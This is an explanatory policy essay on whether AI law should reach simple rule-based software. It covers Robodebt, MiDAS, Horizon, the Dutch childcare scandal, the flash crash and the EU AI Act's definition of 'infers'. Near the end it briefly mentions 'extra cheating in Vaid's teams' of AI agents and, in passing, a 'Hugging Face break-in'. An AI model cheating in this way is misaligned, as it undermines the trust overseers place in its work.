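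Robodebt is therefore not an emergent hazard, and a law aimed only at emergent hazards would rightly ignore it. Whether other law dealt with it adequately is a separate question. The government has cancelled or refunded the debts and paid A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. They can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of individually assessed payments, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

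### MiDAS: bad data and automatic accusations

In 2013 Michigan started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud in unemployment claims. For almost two years its Unemployment Insurance Agency let the software make findings of fraud without active human oversight. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a major fault in importing data, so that the agency often accused people when the system lacked the information needed to judge them. Claimants in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, also alleged that the agency had spread a person's income evenly across a period though she had worked for only part of it, the same mistake as in Robodebt.

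The 93% error rate in that headline came from an initial review. The agency later went through all of the more than 62,000 cases and reversed 70% of them, as reported in Michigan Public's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). The breakdown in SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, published by a Michigan business association, separates the cases by who had handled them:

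| How the agency reached its finding of fraud | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Human involvement seems to have helped, though the table isn't proof, because the cases that went to investigators may have been stronger to begin with. Even so, 44% of the fraud findings that a person had looked at were wrong, and a legal right to human review won't fix that by itself.

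The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, and an agreement in a federal lawsuit made the change binding in February 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency refunded about US$21 million. Compensation for other harm took longer, and the Michigan Supreme Court confirmed only in July 2022, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), that claimants could seek damages for a breach of their constitutional right to due process. The University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy (2024) reports that they obtained a US$20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years.

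### Horizon: code that nobody outside could check

Robodebt's rule fits on one line, and anyone who saw it could have found the error. Other rule-based software is far too large to check this way. From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. The subpostmasters who ran these branches, most of them self-employed, had to repay any shortfall for which the Post Office held them responsible. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft or false accounting.

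In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court held that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on numerous occasions. In one case the court examined, a member of staff recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, the screen didn't clear, and she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch was supposed to hold £32,000 and appeared to be £24,000 short.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, in the first volume of its final report (July 2025), estimated that about 1,000 people across the UK were convicted on the basis of Horizon data. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. By the time of the report, about 10,000 people were eligible for financial redress.

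Horizon is a difficult case for both sides of the dispute over scope. A law on advanced systems would not have covered it, because it contained no machine learning. A law on automated decisions might well have missed it too, because the software kept accounts, while human investigators, prosecutors and juries drew the conclusions. Horizon also weakens the argument that people can inspect rule-based software. Subpostmasters couldn't see the code or Fujitsu's records of known errors, and it took a group of 555 claimants and a long trial to expose the faults.

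### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who pay for childcare can claim an allowance from the tax authority. For years officials applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had received €8,000 and could not prove she had paid the last €300 of her own share might have to return all of it. This ruined families, and officials had treated many of them as fraudsters over small errors. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020), a parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, which had upheld the rule. The government resigned a month later.

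The tax authority also used a learning system, a risk model trained on earlier applications. The model scored new applications so that officials could check those most likely to contain errors. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

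The model influenced who came under examination, and the all-or-nothing rule determined what happened to them afterwards. Without the model, officials would have picked families in some other way and the rule would still have ruined them. With a proportionate rule, the model would still have discriminated, but a parent with a missing receipt would have owed €300. A law covering only learning systems would reach the discrimination and leave the larger part of the financial harm alone. (The scoring systems used by welfare agencies in Austria and France are also hard to place on one side of such a line.)

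### The flash crash

So far the harm has come from bad rules, data or code, and in each case somebody could in principle have found the fault by examining one system. The fall in US share prices on 6 May 2010 was different. The fullest official account of it is a September 2010 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

That afternoon, when investors were already nervous, an investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about US$4.1 billion. It used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule was meant to stop the seller from swamping a quiet market. But high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and resell within seconds and avoid holding much stock, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often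 to one another, and these trades counted towards the volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If the same contracts then pass back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them.

At the worst point, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Prices collapsed, and an automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return. The disorder lasted longer in the shares of individual companies, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values shortly before, and some shares sold for a penny.

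The report doesn't prove that every program involved ran on hand-written rules, and some firms may have fitted theirs to data. US authorities also later blamed a London trader's fake orders for part of the instability. But the feedback between the 9% rule and the firms' habit of reselling doesn't require learning. Nobody intended or specified the result, even though each program did what its owner intended. That makes it an emergent hazard, and it was also a societal one because it threatened a market that millions of people's savings depend on.

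The flash crash therefore shows that connection and speed can be enough to create an emergent hazard, even without learning. A law meant only to control emergent hazards would still cover too few systems if its scope clause used "learns from data" as a proxy for "may surprise us". It would need to cover connection and speed in some way too. Learning still widens the range of possible surprises, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

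One way is to write rules that don't mention software. Five weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved "circuit breakers" that paused trading in a share if its price moved too far within five minutes. They applied whether a person or a program had placed the orders, so nobody had to define what counts as an algorithm. This is the best example in the record of existing regulation dealing quickly with a harm from simple automation. But it worked in unusual conditions, because prices are public, the damage showed up within minutes, and regulators already had power over the exchanges and access to their trading records.

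### Existing law applied, but slowly

Defenders of a narrow scope can point out that existing law covered all of these cases. Robodebt breached existing social security legislation. Michigan's claimants had a constitutional right to due process, and data-protection law applied to the Dutch risk model. Courts decided the Horizon cases under ordinary contract and criminal law. An AI statute would have added another prohibition on things that were already unlawful.

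That is correct, but the people affected needed the law to stop the harm as well as forbid it. How long it took to stop the harm varied enormously.

| Case | Harm under way by | What stopped it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Afternoon of 6 May 2010 | Automatic pause, then recovery | Under an hour |
| MiDAS | 2013 | The agency ended automatic findings in August 2015 | Nearly 2 years |
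| Robodebt | July 2015 | Legal advice and a court case in late 2019 | Over 4 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014 at the latest | The highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019 | Over 5 years |
| Horizon | About 2000 | Prosecutions ended around 2015; the High Court ruled in December 2019 | About 15 years, or 20 to the ruling |

Existing law made the Horizon cases worse. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors to show that the computer behind their evidence was reliable, but Parliament repealed it just as Horizon was being rolled out to post office branches. Subpostmasters then had to cast doubt on a system whose records they could not see.

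Robodebt shows most clearly why the delays were so long. People could win appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rejected averaging in numerous decisions, according to the Federal Court of Australia. But a win cancelled only that person's debt, and the scheme kept running for everyone else. Carney argues that the government gamed the tribunal process to avoid accountability, that the ombudsman's office failed to scrutinise the scheme's legality, and that parliamentary committees lacked the expert help to find the flaw. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important tribunal decisions of this kind, which would at least let claimants learn from each other's successes. Robodebt was thus a societal hazard, even though its rule was trivially simple.

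Carney also considers a future scheme that is like Robodebt in every way but lawful. Only the courts stopped the original, and they did so on a point of law. He doubts that, under the accountability system of the time, a lawful but equally wrong version would have ended without a change of government. If he is right, the law's eventual success against Robodebt was partly luck. He thinks reforms since then have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but have neglected harm to whole groups, and that a new scheme's workings could still be secret.

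An AI law would not necessarily have done better. Officials who kept averaging out of a Cabinet proposal could have kept it out of an AI risk assessment too. Unless somebody else can check the documents a law requires, their accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write them. To address this weakness, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Agencies would tell the public when they use automated decisions, provide a clear route to review, and release their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. The commission also recommended a body with power to audit such systems. These recommendations cover every kind of automation. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, from the Senate inquiry into AI, likewise notes that automated decisions are older than AI and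 include traditional rule-based systems.

### Two readings of Robodebt

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* uses Robodebt to argue against special rules for AI. The Center, part of a US think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), was responding to an Australian plan for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk AI. It says the fundamental problem was that the government designed a bad policy and deployed it without legal review, supervision or a decent appeals process, rather than the algorithm's capabilities. The Center argues that rules for AI would target the wrong problem and create a false sense of security, so Australia should concentrate on who is accountable for decisions and whether anyone can trace how they were made.

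*Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), by legal scholars at the University of New South Wales's Allens Hub, also starts from Robodebt and argues that the harms people associate with AI are rarely limited to one type of technology. Explicitly programmed systems can spread errors on a large scale, as Robodebt did, and organisations used ordinary statistics and stereotypes to discriminate long before machine learning. If regulators address these harms only where AI is involved, they will miss problems that already exist.

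The Center and the UNSW Allens Hub both oppose a general AI law, but they disagree about how much is wrong with Australia's existing law. The Center mostly wants better oversight and is wary of rules based on public fear. The UNSW Allens Hub wants substantial reform of privacy, discrimination, consumer and administrative law, and lists the gaps. For example, eighteen federal Acts and regulations allow computer programs to make official decisions, and under some of them the only test is whether the program is "functioning correctly". That test suits neither learning systems nor rule-based ones. A learning system is built to reach a certain rate of accuracy, so it will get some cases wrong even when it works as designed. Robodebt's rule-based software could also have passed the test, because it correctly divided by 26 as it was programmed to do.

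The Allens Hub has the stronger reading. The Center is right that public administration failed, but its remedy assumes that accountability can improve without much new law. The record of the tribunal, the ombudsman and parliament suggests otherwise. The Center also plays down the difference automation made. Officials had matched tax and welfare data before 2015, according to Carney, but Robodebt removed human investigation. This allowed a bad inference to reach hundreds of thousands of people before anyone had to defend it in a single case.

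Greenleaf, Mowbray and Chung (2023), in *Regulation of (generative) AI requires continuous oversight*, raise a practical objection to leaving simple software out of AI regulation. Once a learning system has shown that a result is possible, a programmer may be able to reproduce it with explicit rules. Two products could then do the same thing to the same people while only one fell under the law. Greenleaf and his colleagues would instead choose what to regulate by its level of risk. Their objection is strong for software that scores and sorts people, where a short list of rules can often imitate a model, but weak for an agent that repairs software, because nobody knows how to write its behaviour down as rules.

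The Hugging Face break-in has left no comparable record of ruined households, wrongful convictions or deaths. Supporters of the proposal can fairly answer that past harm is a poor guide to systems whose abilities are still growing. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission warned that more sophisticated AI could have even more disastrous effects, because of its speed and scale and because its failures would be harder to understand. But the possibility of greater future harm is a reason to add rules for advanced systems, not to neglect simple ones.

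The Royal Commission's remedies support treating rule-based automation differently from advanced AI. If the government had published Robodebt's business rules in 2015, a welfare lawyer could have found the error in an afternoon. She would learn almost nothing from the billions of weights in a language model, and would need tests, incident reports and access to the developer's staff instead. The duties for rule-based automation can therefore be simpler and cheaper than those for advanced AI, provided that some law imposes them.

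## Can a legal definition separate learning systems from simple software?

If makers of simple software and makers of advanced AI are to have different duties, the law must define the difference between the two. The European Union spent three years on such a definition, and its AI Act now relies mostly on a single verb, "infers". That verb covers a language model and excludes a benefits calculator, but it works badly for statistical scores and expert systems, which make up much of the software used to judge people.

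### From a list of techniques to a verb

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 defined AI by listing techniques in an annex. Software counted as AI if its developers had used machine learning, a logic- or knowledge-based approach, or a statistical, search or optimisation method. Knowledge-based approaches included expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. Such a list is easy to use because developers know which techniques they chose, but this one was very broad. AlgorithmWatch pointed out in *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope* that an Excel sheet with a statistical formula could have qualified.

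Commission staff soon began to read their own draft more narrowly. In the summer of 2021 they told public-sector users of automated systems that AI meant only systems whose rules people had not influenced. They said expert systems were not AI, although the draft listed them by name. In October a press officer gave AlgorithmWatch another test, under which software is AI when "a mathematical or algorithmic specification is intractable". That test never reached the final text, but it comes close to the idea behind the proposal to regulate emergent hazards, since it describes software whose behaviour nobody can write down.

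The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, wanted a narrower law too. In November 2021 Slovenia, then its chair, proposed covering only "learning systems". A Council redraft of one of the Act's introductory passages distinguished AI from "more classic software systems and programming". LSTS, a law and technology research group in Brussels, announced that the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt would call excluding such software a grave mistake. She thought much classic decision software belonged in the logic- and knowledge-based group and should count as high-risk whenever its output might disadvantage, discriminate against or manipulate people. She also thought data-protection law gave those people different and inadequate protection.

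A year later the governments compromised on the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), which kept machine learning and the logic- and knowledge-based approaches but dropped the statistical group. The stated aim was to give clear enough criteria for telling AI from simpler software.

The final AI Act has no list of techniques. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, trace how the drafters moved from defining AI by its methods to defining it by its functions, under the influence of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found that most definitions in regulations and standards descend from the OECD's work, which draws heavily on a well-known AI textbook. Article 3(1) of the Act follows the OECD wording closely. But the OECD wrote its definition for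 a set of non-binding principles, where little depended on borderline cases, whereas in the Act the same wording determines who has legal duties.

Perhaps for that reason, the drafters added an explanation in recital 12. Recitals introduce an EU law and guide its interpretation, but create no duties by themselves. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It also names two kinds of technique that allow a system to infer: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. These are two of the three groups from 2021, but they are no longer in the binding text.

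### Seven elements and one filter

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) into seven elements. The Commission first published them in February 2025 and issued the formal version that July. The table applies each element to the benefits calculator, the clearest example of software that the Act should leave out.

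| Element of Article 3(1) | What is enough to meet it | Does the calculator meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Running on any kind of computing hardware | Yes |
| "Varying levels of autonomy" | Producing an output that nobody controls by hand | Yes |
| "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because this element is optional | Doesn't matter |
| "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Either kind of objective | Yes |
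| "Infers" how to generate outputs | Development with an AI technique | No |
| Outputs such as predictions or decisions | Almost any output, because the list is open | Yes |
| Can influence an environment | The mere possibility of influence | Yes |

Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning while people use it. Under the EU AI Act, an AI system "may" be adaptive, so the European Commission treats adaptiveness as optional. Requiring it would have excluded simple software, but also most language models, whose weights usually stay fixed after release.

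Under the guidelines, the autonomy requirement rules out only systems that work solely with full manual involvement. A system that needs a person to type in the data still has some independence if it then produces the output itself. The benefits calculator works this way, so it seems to pass. In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, Villalobos-Quesada asks what software could fail this test, since all computing involves some automatic operation. She notes that rule-based spell checkers, tax calculators and appointment schedulers can also satisfy the definition's machine, objectives, output and influence elements.

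The OECD's wording helps explain why autonomy and adaptiveness exclude so little software from the EU's definition. The OECD mentions them in a separate sentence, as ways in which AI systems differ from one another. The EU moved them into the definition itself but kept the wording that lets them vary, and a property that may be present to any degree can hardly exclude anything. That leaves inference as the element that could separate learning systems from simple software.

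### When do written rules count as inference?

In a loose sense, every program infers, because it gets an output from an input. The European Commission avoids counting every program as AI by emphasizing the word "how". On its reading, a system "infers how" to generate outputs if its developers used an AI technique to derive how it works, usually while building it. The definition's seven elements need not all be present at every stage, so a model fitted to data once and then frozen can still be AI.

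This reading is sensible and fairly clear for machine learning. A spam filter learns from e-mails that people have labelled, and nobody writes its rules. But the reading makes a program's legal status depend on how people built it rather than on how it behaves, which causes problems later.

The logic- and knowledge-based approaches are hard to separate from ordinary software. Recital 12 describes them as inferring from encoded knowledge or from a symbolic representation of the task. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, object that this description could fit every program ever written. They prefer a narrow reading, and illustrate it with software that decides asylum claims. On this reading, the software is AI if it learned its method from data, but not if it applies rules that people wrote, however complex the rules or grave the decision.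 A purely logical system would also be AI if it first worked out a method for deciding claims and then applied it, but the logicians they informally consulted doubted that such a system could exist.

If Hermanns and his colleagues are right, recital 12 covers a kind of software with few or no examples. The European Commission disagrees. Paragraph 39 of its guidelines gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, because their developers encoded doctors' knowledge and the software drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Yet paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", in a passage about software too simple to handle the complexity a self-driving car faces. The two paragraphs do not strictly contradict each other, since some expert systems could be AI and others not. But the Commission does not explain how the developer of a medical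 expert system would know which kind she has.

Suppose a doctor supplies two rules: a patient with a fever and a stiff neck may have meningitis, and a patient who may have meningitis must go to hospital. One programmer stores both rules in a knowledge base and adds an inference engine, a general program that links rules into chains. The engine infers possible meningitis from the symptoms, then infers that the patient must go to hospital. A second programmer writes one line of code that sends anyone with a fever and a stiff neck to hospital. Both programs send the same patients, and all their medical knowledge comes from the doctor. The first program is probably AI under paragraph 39, but recital 12 seems to exclude the second.

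The distinction makes more sense with thousands of rules, because an engine can combine them in ways that nobody has traced. The legal scholar Krönke, whom Hermanns and colleagues cite, similarly argues that a law concerned with opacity should cover complex rule-based systems in general, because they can be as opaque as learned ones. This is a good argument about the law's purpose, but it is hard to reconcile with a recital that excludes human-written rules without mentioning complexity.

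### The Commission's four exclusions

Paragraphs 42 to 51 of the guidelines describe four kinds of system that fall outside the definition, even though some of them have a limited capacity to infer.

**Mathematical optimisation.** Some software uses machine learning to speed up established calculations. A weather service may use it to approximate cloud physics so that forecasts run faster, and a satellite operator may use it to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. These are learning systems by any technical standard, but the European Commission excludes them because they improve computing performance and do not adjust a decision-making model. It adds that many years of use may indicate that a system does not go beyond "basic data processing".

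**Basic data processing** includes databases that sort and filter, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards. These programs carry out fixed instructions or present data, and involve no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage.

**Classical heuristics.** A heuristic is a rule of thumb for finding a good enough answer. The guidelines give the example of a chess program that uses minimax, which looks ahead through possible moves and assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Such a program can assess a position without having learned from data.

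Some programs make only simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average or telling customers the average time it takes to resolve a complaint. The Commission concedes that they may technically use machine learning, but excludes them because a "basic statistical learning rule" could perform just as well.

The chess example conflicts with paragraph 39 of the same document, which lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI, because minimax is a search method. Paragraph 39 also lists sorting and matching among the operations by which a knowledge-based system can reason, although a database that sorts is the standard example of basic data processing. The list repeats the logic- and knowledge-based group of the 2021 annex almost word for word. The conflict may have arisen because the Commission brought back this part of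 a broad definition and then added exclusions from a narrower one.

Long use is a poor test because a technique's age has nothing to do with what the technique can do to people. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties called the reasoning behind the test bizarre in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It was responding to the February version, and the July text kept the passage. The test would also narrow the law's scope as today's methods age. And it conflicts with the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes judging people's creditworthiness. Lenders have used statistical models for this for decades, so if long use took a method out of scope, the entry would no longer cover many of the systems it most obviously describes.

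Performance is an even stranger test. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 welfare claimants have been overpaid. A program that clears everybody is right about 950 of them, or 95%. An agency then fits a model to past cases. The model flags 50 people, of whom 25 really were overpaid, so it wrongly accuses 25 people, misses another 25, and is also right about 950. The model would seem to be exempt if performance means accuracy, since a trivial rule does just as well, but not if it means the number of overpayments found, which is 25 for the model and none for the rule. Villalobos-Quesada observes that the Commission sets no criterion or threshold for performance. Worse, the 25 people wrongly accused would lose the Act's protection because the model performs badly, and the agency could bring the model within the law by improving it.

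### Does logistic regression count?

Most of the practical dispute concerns logistic regression, a statistical method that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. It gives each factor a weight, adds up the weighted factors and converts the total into a probability:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The x's are facts about a case, such as a person's age, and the w's are weights that a computer finds by fitting the formula to past cases. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives about 88%. Once the weights are known, anyone can apply them with a pocket calculator.

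Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". ICCL reads this as excluding regression only where it serves to optimise something, although a quick reading suggests that all regression falls outside the Act. The next few paragraphs support ICCL's reading, because they contrast faster computation with changes to "decision making models". An agency that fits a regression to decide who gets benefits is making a decision model, so ICCL concludes that the system stays in scope. Villalobos-Quesada also thinks paragraph 42 probably concerns software for speeding up regression rather than regression itself.

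ICCL also argues from recital 12, which describes inference as going beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". Any one of the three should be enough, and regression is plainly a form of modelling. ICCL's reading is better for decisions about people. But the guidelines don't state it, and interest groups, including an association of credit-data companies, have disputed that regression models are AI systems.

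Villalobos-Quesada tested the definition on a real model of this kind. SPIDeRR, which is still in development, estimates the probability of a rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the factors, such as joint pain and morning stiffness, and a computer fitted the weights. Once the program is in use, the weights will stay fixed, and it will run only when a patient or doctor asks for a result. She found inference and some autonomy during development but little or none of either in use, and could not settle whether SPIDeRR is an AI system.

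She may be more doubtful than the guidelines require. If "infers how" refers mainly to the building phase, as the Commission says, then SPIDeRR inferred its weights and counts as an AI system, unless it falls under the exclusion for simple prediction. But that exclusion depends on the undefined measure of performance, so she is still right that a research group with legal expertise and full knowledge of its own software cannot be sure whether the AI Act applies. Her group has seen people respond to this uncertainty by treating simple statistics as AI to be safe, and a Dutch NGO advises organisations to do so.

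### One scoring rule with three authors

A definition based on how people made a program can give different answers for identical programs. Suppose a city council pays emergency grants to households in trouble, and chooses them with ten lines of code:

```
score = 0
if rent_arrears: score += 3
if child_under_five: score += 2
if lost_job_this_year: score += 2
if long_term_illness: score += 2
if lives_with_working_adult: score -= 2
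if has_savings: score -= 3
if had_grant_last_year: score -= 1
if score >= 4: pay_grant()
else: refuse_grant()
```

A mother with a young child and rent arrears scores 3 + 2 = 5 and gets the grant. If her brother lives with her and has a job, she scores 3 and gets nothing. The code gives these results whoever wrote it, but the council could have obtained it in at least three ways.

| Where the weights came from | Is the program an AI system? | Reason |
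|---|---|---|
| An official chose them from experience | No | People alone defined the rules |
| An analyst fitted a regression to old cases and rounded the results | Probably | The weights come from data, though the exclusions leave some doubt |
| A language model wrote the code when an official asked for a scoring rule | Unclear | No person defined the rules alone, but the finished program contains no learned model |

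In the second case, the council would probably also face the Act's high-risk duties, because the list of high-risk uses includes deciding eligibility for essential public benefits. It would face none of these duties in the first case.

The third case is the hardest. Taken literally, the exclusion for rules defined "solely by natural persons" doesn't apply, because a language model chose the weights. The building-phase reading gives the same result, since an AI technique produced the program's method. But much ordinary software now contains code from language models, and it would be absurd to classify an invoice template as an AI system because a programmer had used a language model to write it. A lawyer for the council would reply that the official read the ten lines and approved them, so the rules count as hers. If this reply works, it should also work for an official who reads the results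 of a regression and types them in. Meinel and colleagues discuss rule-based systems that incorporate statistical results in this way, and warn that excluding them would let organisations avoid the law by choosing that form of software.

A program's origin affects what an auditor should ask for. In the first case, an auditor can ask the official why rent arrears count for 3, and she may have a reason. In the second, the reason lies in the old cases. If caseworkers used to be hard on families who share a home, the −2 repeats their prejudice, so a duty to check the data would be useful there, though pointless in the first case. In the third, there may be no reason that anyone can recover. But these differences do not make one program more dangerous than another, and none of the three can surprise anyone who reads it. A law aimed at emergent hazards should therefore classify all three the same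 way.

### Two welfare agencies

Austria's employment agency, the AMS, built an algorithm much like the council's second version. It gave unemployed people an "employability score" that helped determine whether they could get job training. It combined about a dozen variables, including gender, age and nationality, and discriminated against women, as AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019. The agency had suspended it by late 2021.

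In 2021, AlgorithmWatch asked the Commission whether the AMS algorithm, which is simple enough to print on one page, was AI. A spokesperson would not give a final opinion, but said the algorithm fell under the definition because its weights came from a regression on historical data and were not set by people. AlgorithmWatch thought the algorithm would not have been covered under Slovenia's proposal to include only "learning systems", although a regression learns its weights from data in the ordinary technical sense.

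France's family benefits agency, CNAF, uses two systems that fall on different sides of the legal definition. The first calculates what each family receives. It consists of millions of lines of COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and applies rules written by people. It was therefore not AI under the Commission's 2021 reading, and it is not AI under recital 12 either. AlgorithmWatch had revealed that the system could automatically create debts that people did not owe. Like Horizon, a program this large is hard to check by reading its rules.

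The second system chooses whom to investigate. CNAF (2026) calls it "Datamining Données Entrantes" and describes it as a decision aid that directs inspectors to the files most at risk. It analyses the personal data of more than 32 million people each month, according to *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement from the French lawyers' union Syndicat des avocats de France. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch could not find out whether this risk score involved machine learning. This is a general weakness of definitions that depend on how a program was made, because the people with the most reason to invoke the law often cannot see that.

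La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that CNAF published the source code of its current model on 15 January 2026, after earlier refusing to disclose the version in use. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, is the lead claimant in a case against the algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. According to its February 2026 court filing, the published model came into use only that January, while the decision under challenge relied on a 2018 model, which the group had to request separately. The claimants have also given the court an internal CNAF study from 2025 that they say recognises the algorithm's discriminatory effects.

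The claimants base their case on data-protection law and the ban on discrimination, so they can win without anyone deciding whether the score is an AI system. The case therefore supports the view that existing law can deal with such software, but it has moved slowly. Fifteen organisations started it in October 2024, ten more joined in January 2026, and the claimants then expected a public hearing that spring.

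### Other places to put the boundary

Meinel and colleagues would use "limited controllability" as the test instead of technical complexity. They cite COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, among other borderline cases to show that fairly simple software can have high-risk results. Controllability comes closer than inference to what worries supporters of the proposal. It would treat the council's three programs alike and might cover CNAF's millions of lines of COBOL. But control is a matter of degree and depends on who is trying to exercise it. A Fujitsu engineer had far more control over the Post Office's Horizon software than a subpostmaster did. A statute would have to specify whose control counts and how limited it must be, because otherwise developers would be judging their own competence.

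Sun and colleagues address a different boundary, between a "model" and a "system". The AI Act gives separate duties to the providers of each, but it defines only AI systems and general-purpose models, not models in general. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, counting 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of models. In 2022 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's surroundings, but by 2024 it described one as a core component that produces outputs. For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that the model consists of the trained weights and the architecture, or how the network is arranged. The system is the model plus everything else, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

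The distinction between a model and the system built on it has practical consequences. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because parts they had added led the model to produce the obscene replies. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the use of personal data in training. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures, but these changed only the system, and the personal data may have left traces in the model's weights.

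This proposal would help regulators decide who must fix an advanced system. It also matters for hazards that arise between agents, because a law limited to models would not have covered the extra cheating in Vaid's teams, which came from the system and not from the weights. But the proposal does not separate learning systems from simple software, because its working definitions apply only to neural networks.

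The word "infers" is in one respect a bigger problem for the AI Act than for the proposal to concentrate on advanced systems. The Act regulates decisions about benefits, credit and jobs, where short scoring rules are common, so its definition has to either include or exclude them. Hermanns and colleagues expect that most programmers will never face this problem, because their systems either learn from data or obviously don't. A law for the most capable general-purpose models could exclude the council's ten lines without defining inference. But it would have to separate advanced systems from other learning systems, and "infers" can't do that because it applies to spam filters as well as frontier models.

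### No ruling, and no amendment

The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, found two cases before the Court that invoke the Act's substantive provisions, both referred by a district court in Sofia. The Court had not decided either case when Smith wrote in May 2026.

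In the first, a telephone company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025) reports his argument that the company's automatic fee calculation is subject to Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists seventeen questions from the Sofia court. None is about whether the billing software is an AI system under Article 3(1), and one refers to invoices from "artificial intelligence or another automated system" as if the difference did not matter. If the software multiplies minutes by a tariff, it is like the benefits calculator, and recital 12 excludes it. Even so, it is reasonable for the customer to want to know how the company calculated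 his bill.

The second case is a dispute between two insurers. A court expert prepared his report with software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", and the Sofia court asks whether this makes the software a high-risk AI system. The question groups automated outcomes with AI, which the definition is meant to separate, so the judges could hardly answer yes without addressing the boundary. They may not need to address it, because according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the high-risk entry for courts literally covers software used by or on behalf of a judicial authority, and an expert is not a judicial authority. Smith doubts that either case can succeed under Article 86, at least for now.

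Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 through the "Digital Omnibus", a package best known for delaying the rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged but narrowed the meaning of "safety component", a term that helps to decide which AI systems in products are high-risk. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The lawmakers explained that the old wording risked making more systems high-risk than the danger justified.

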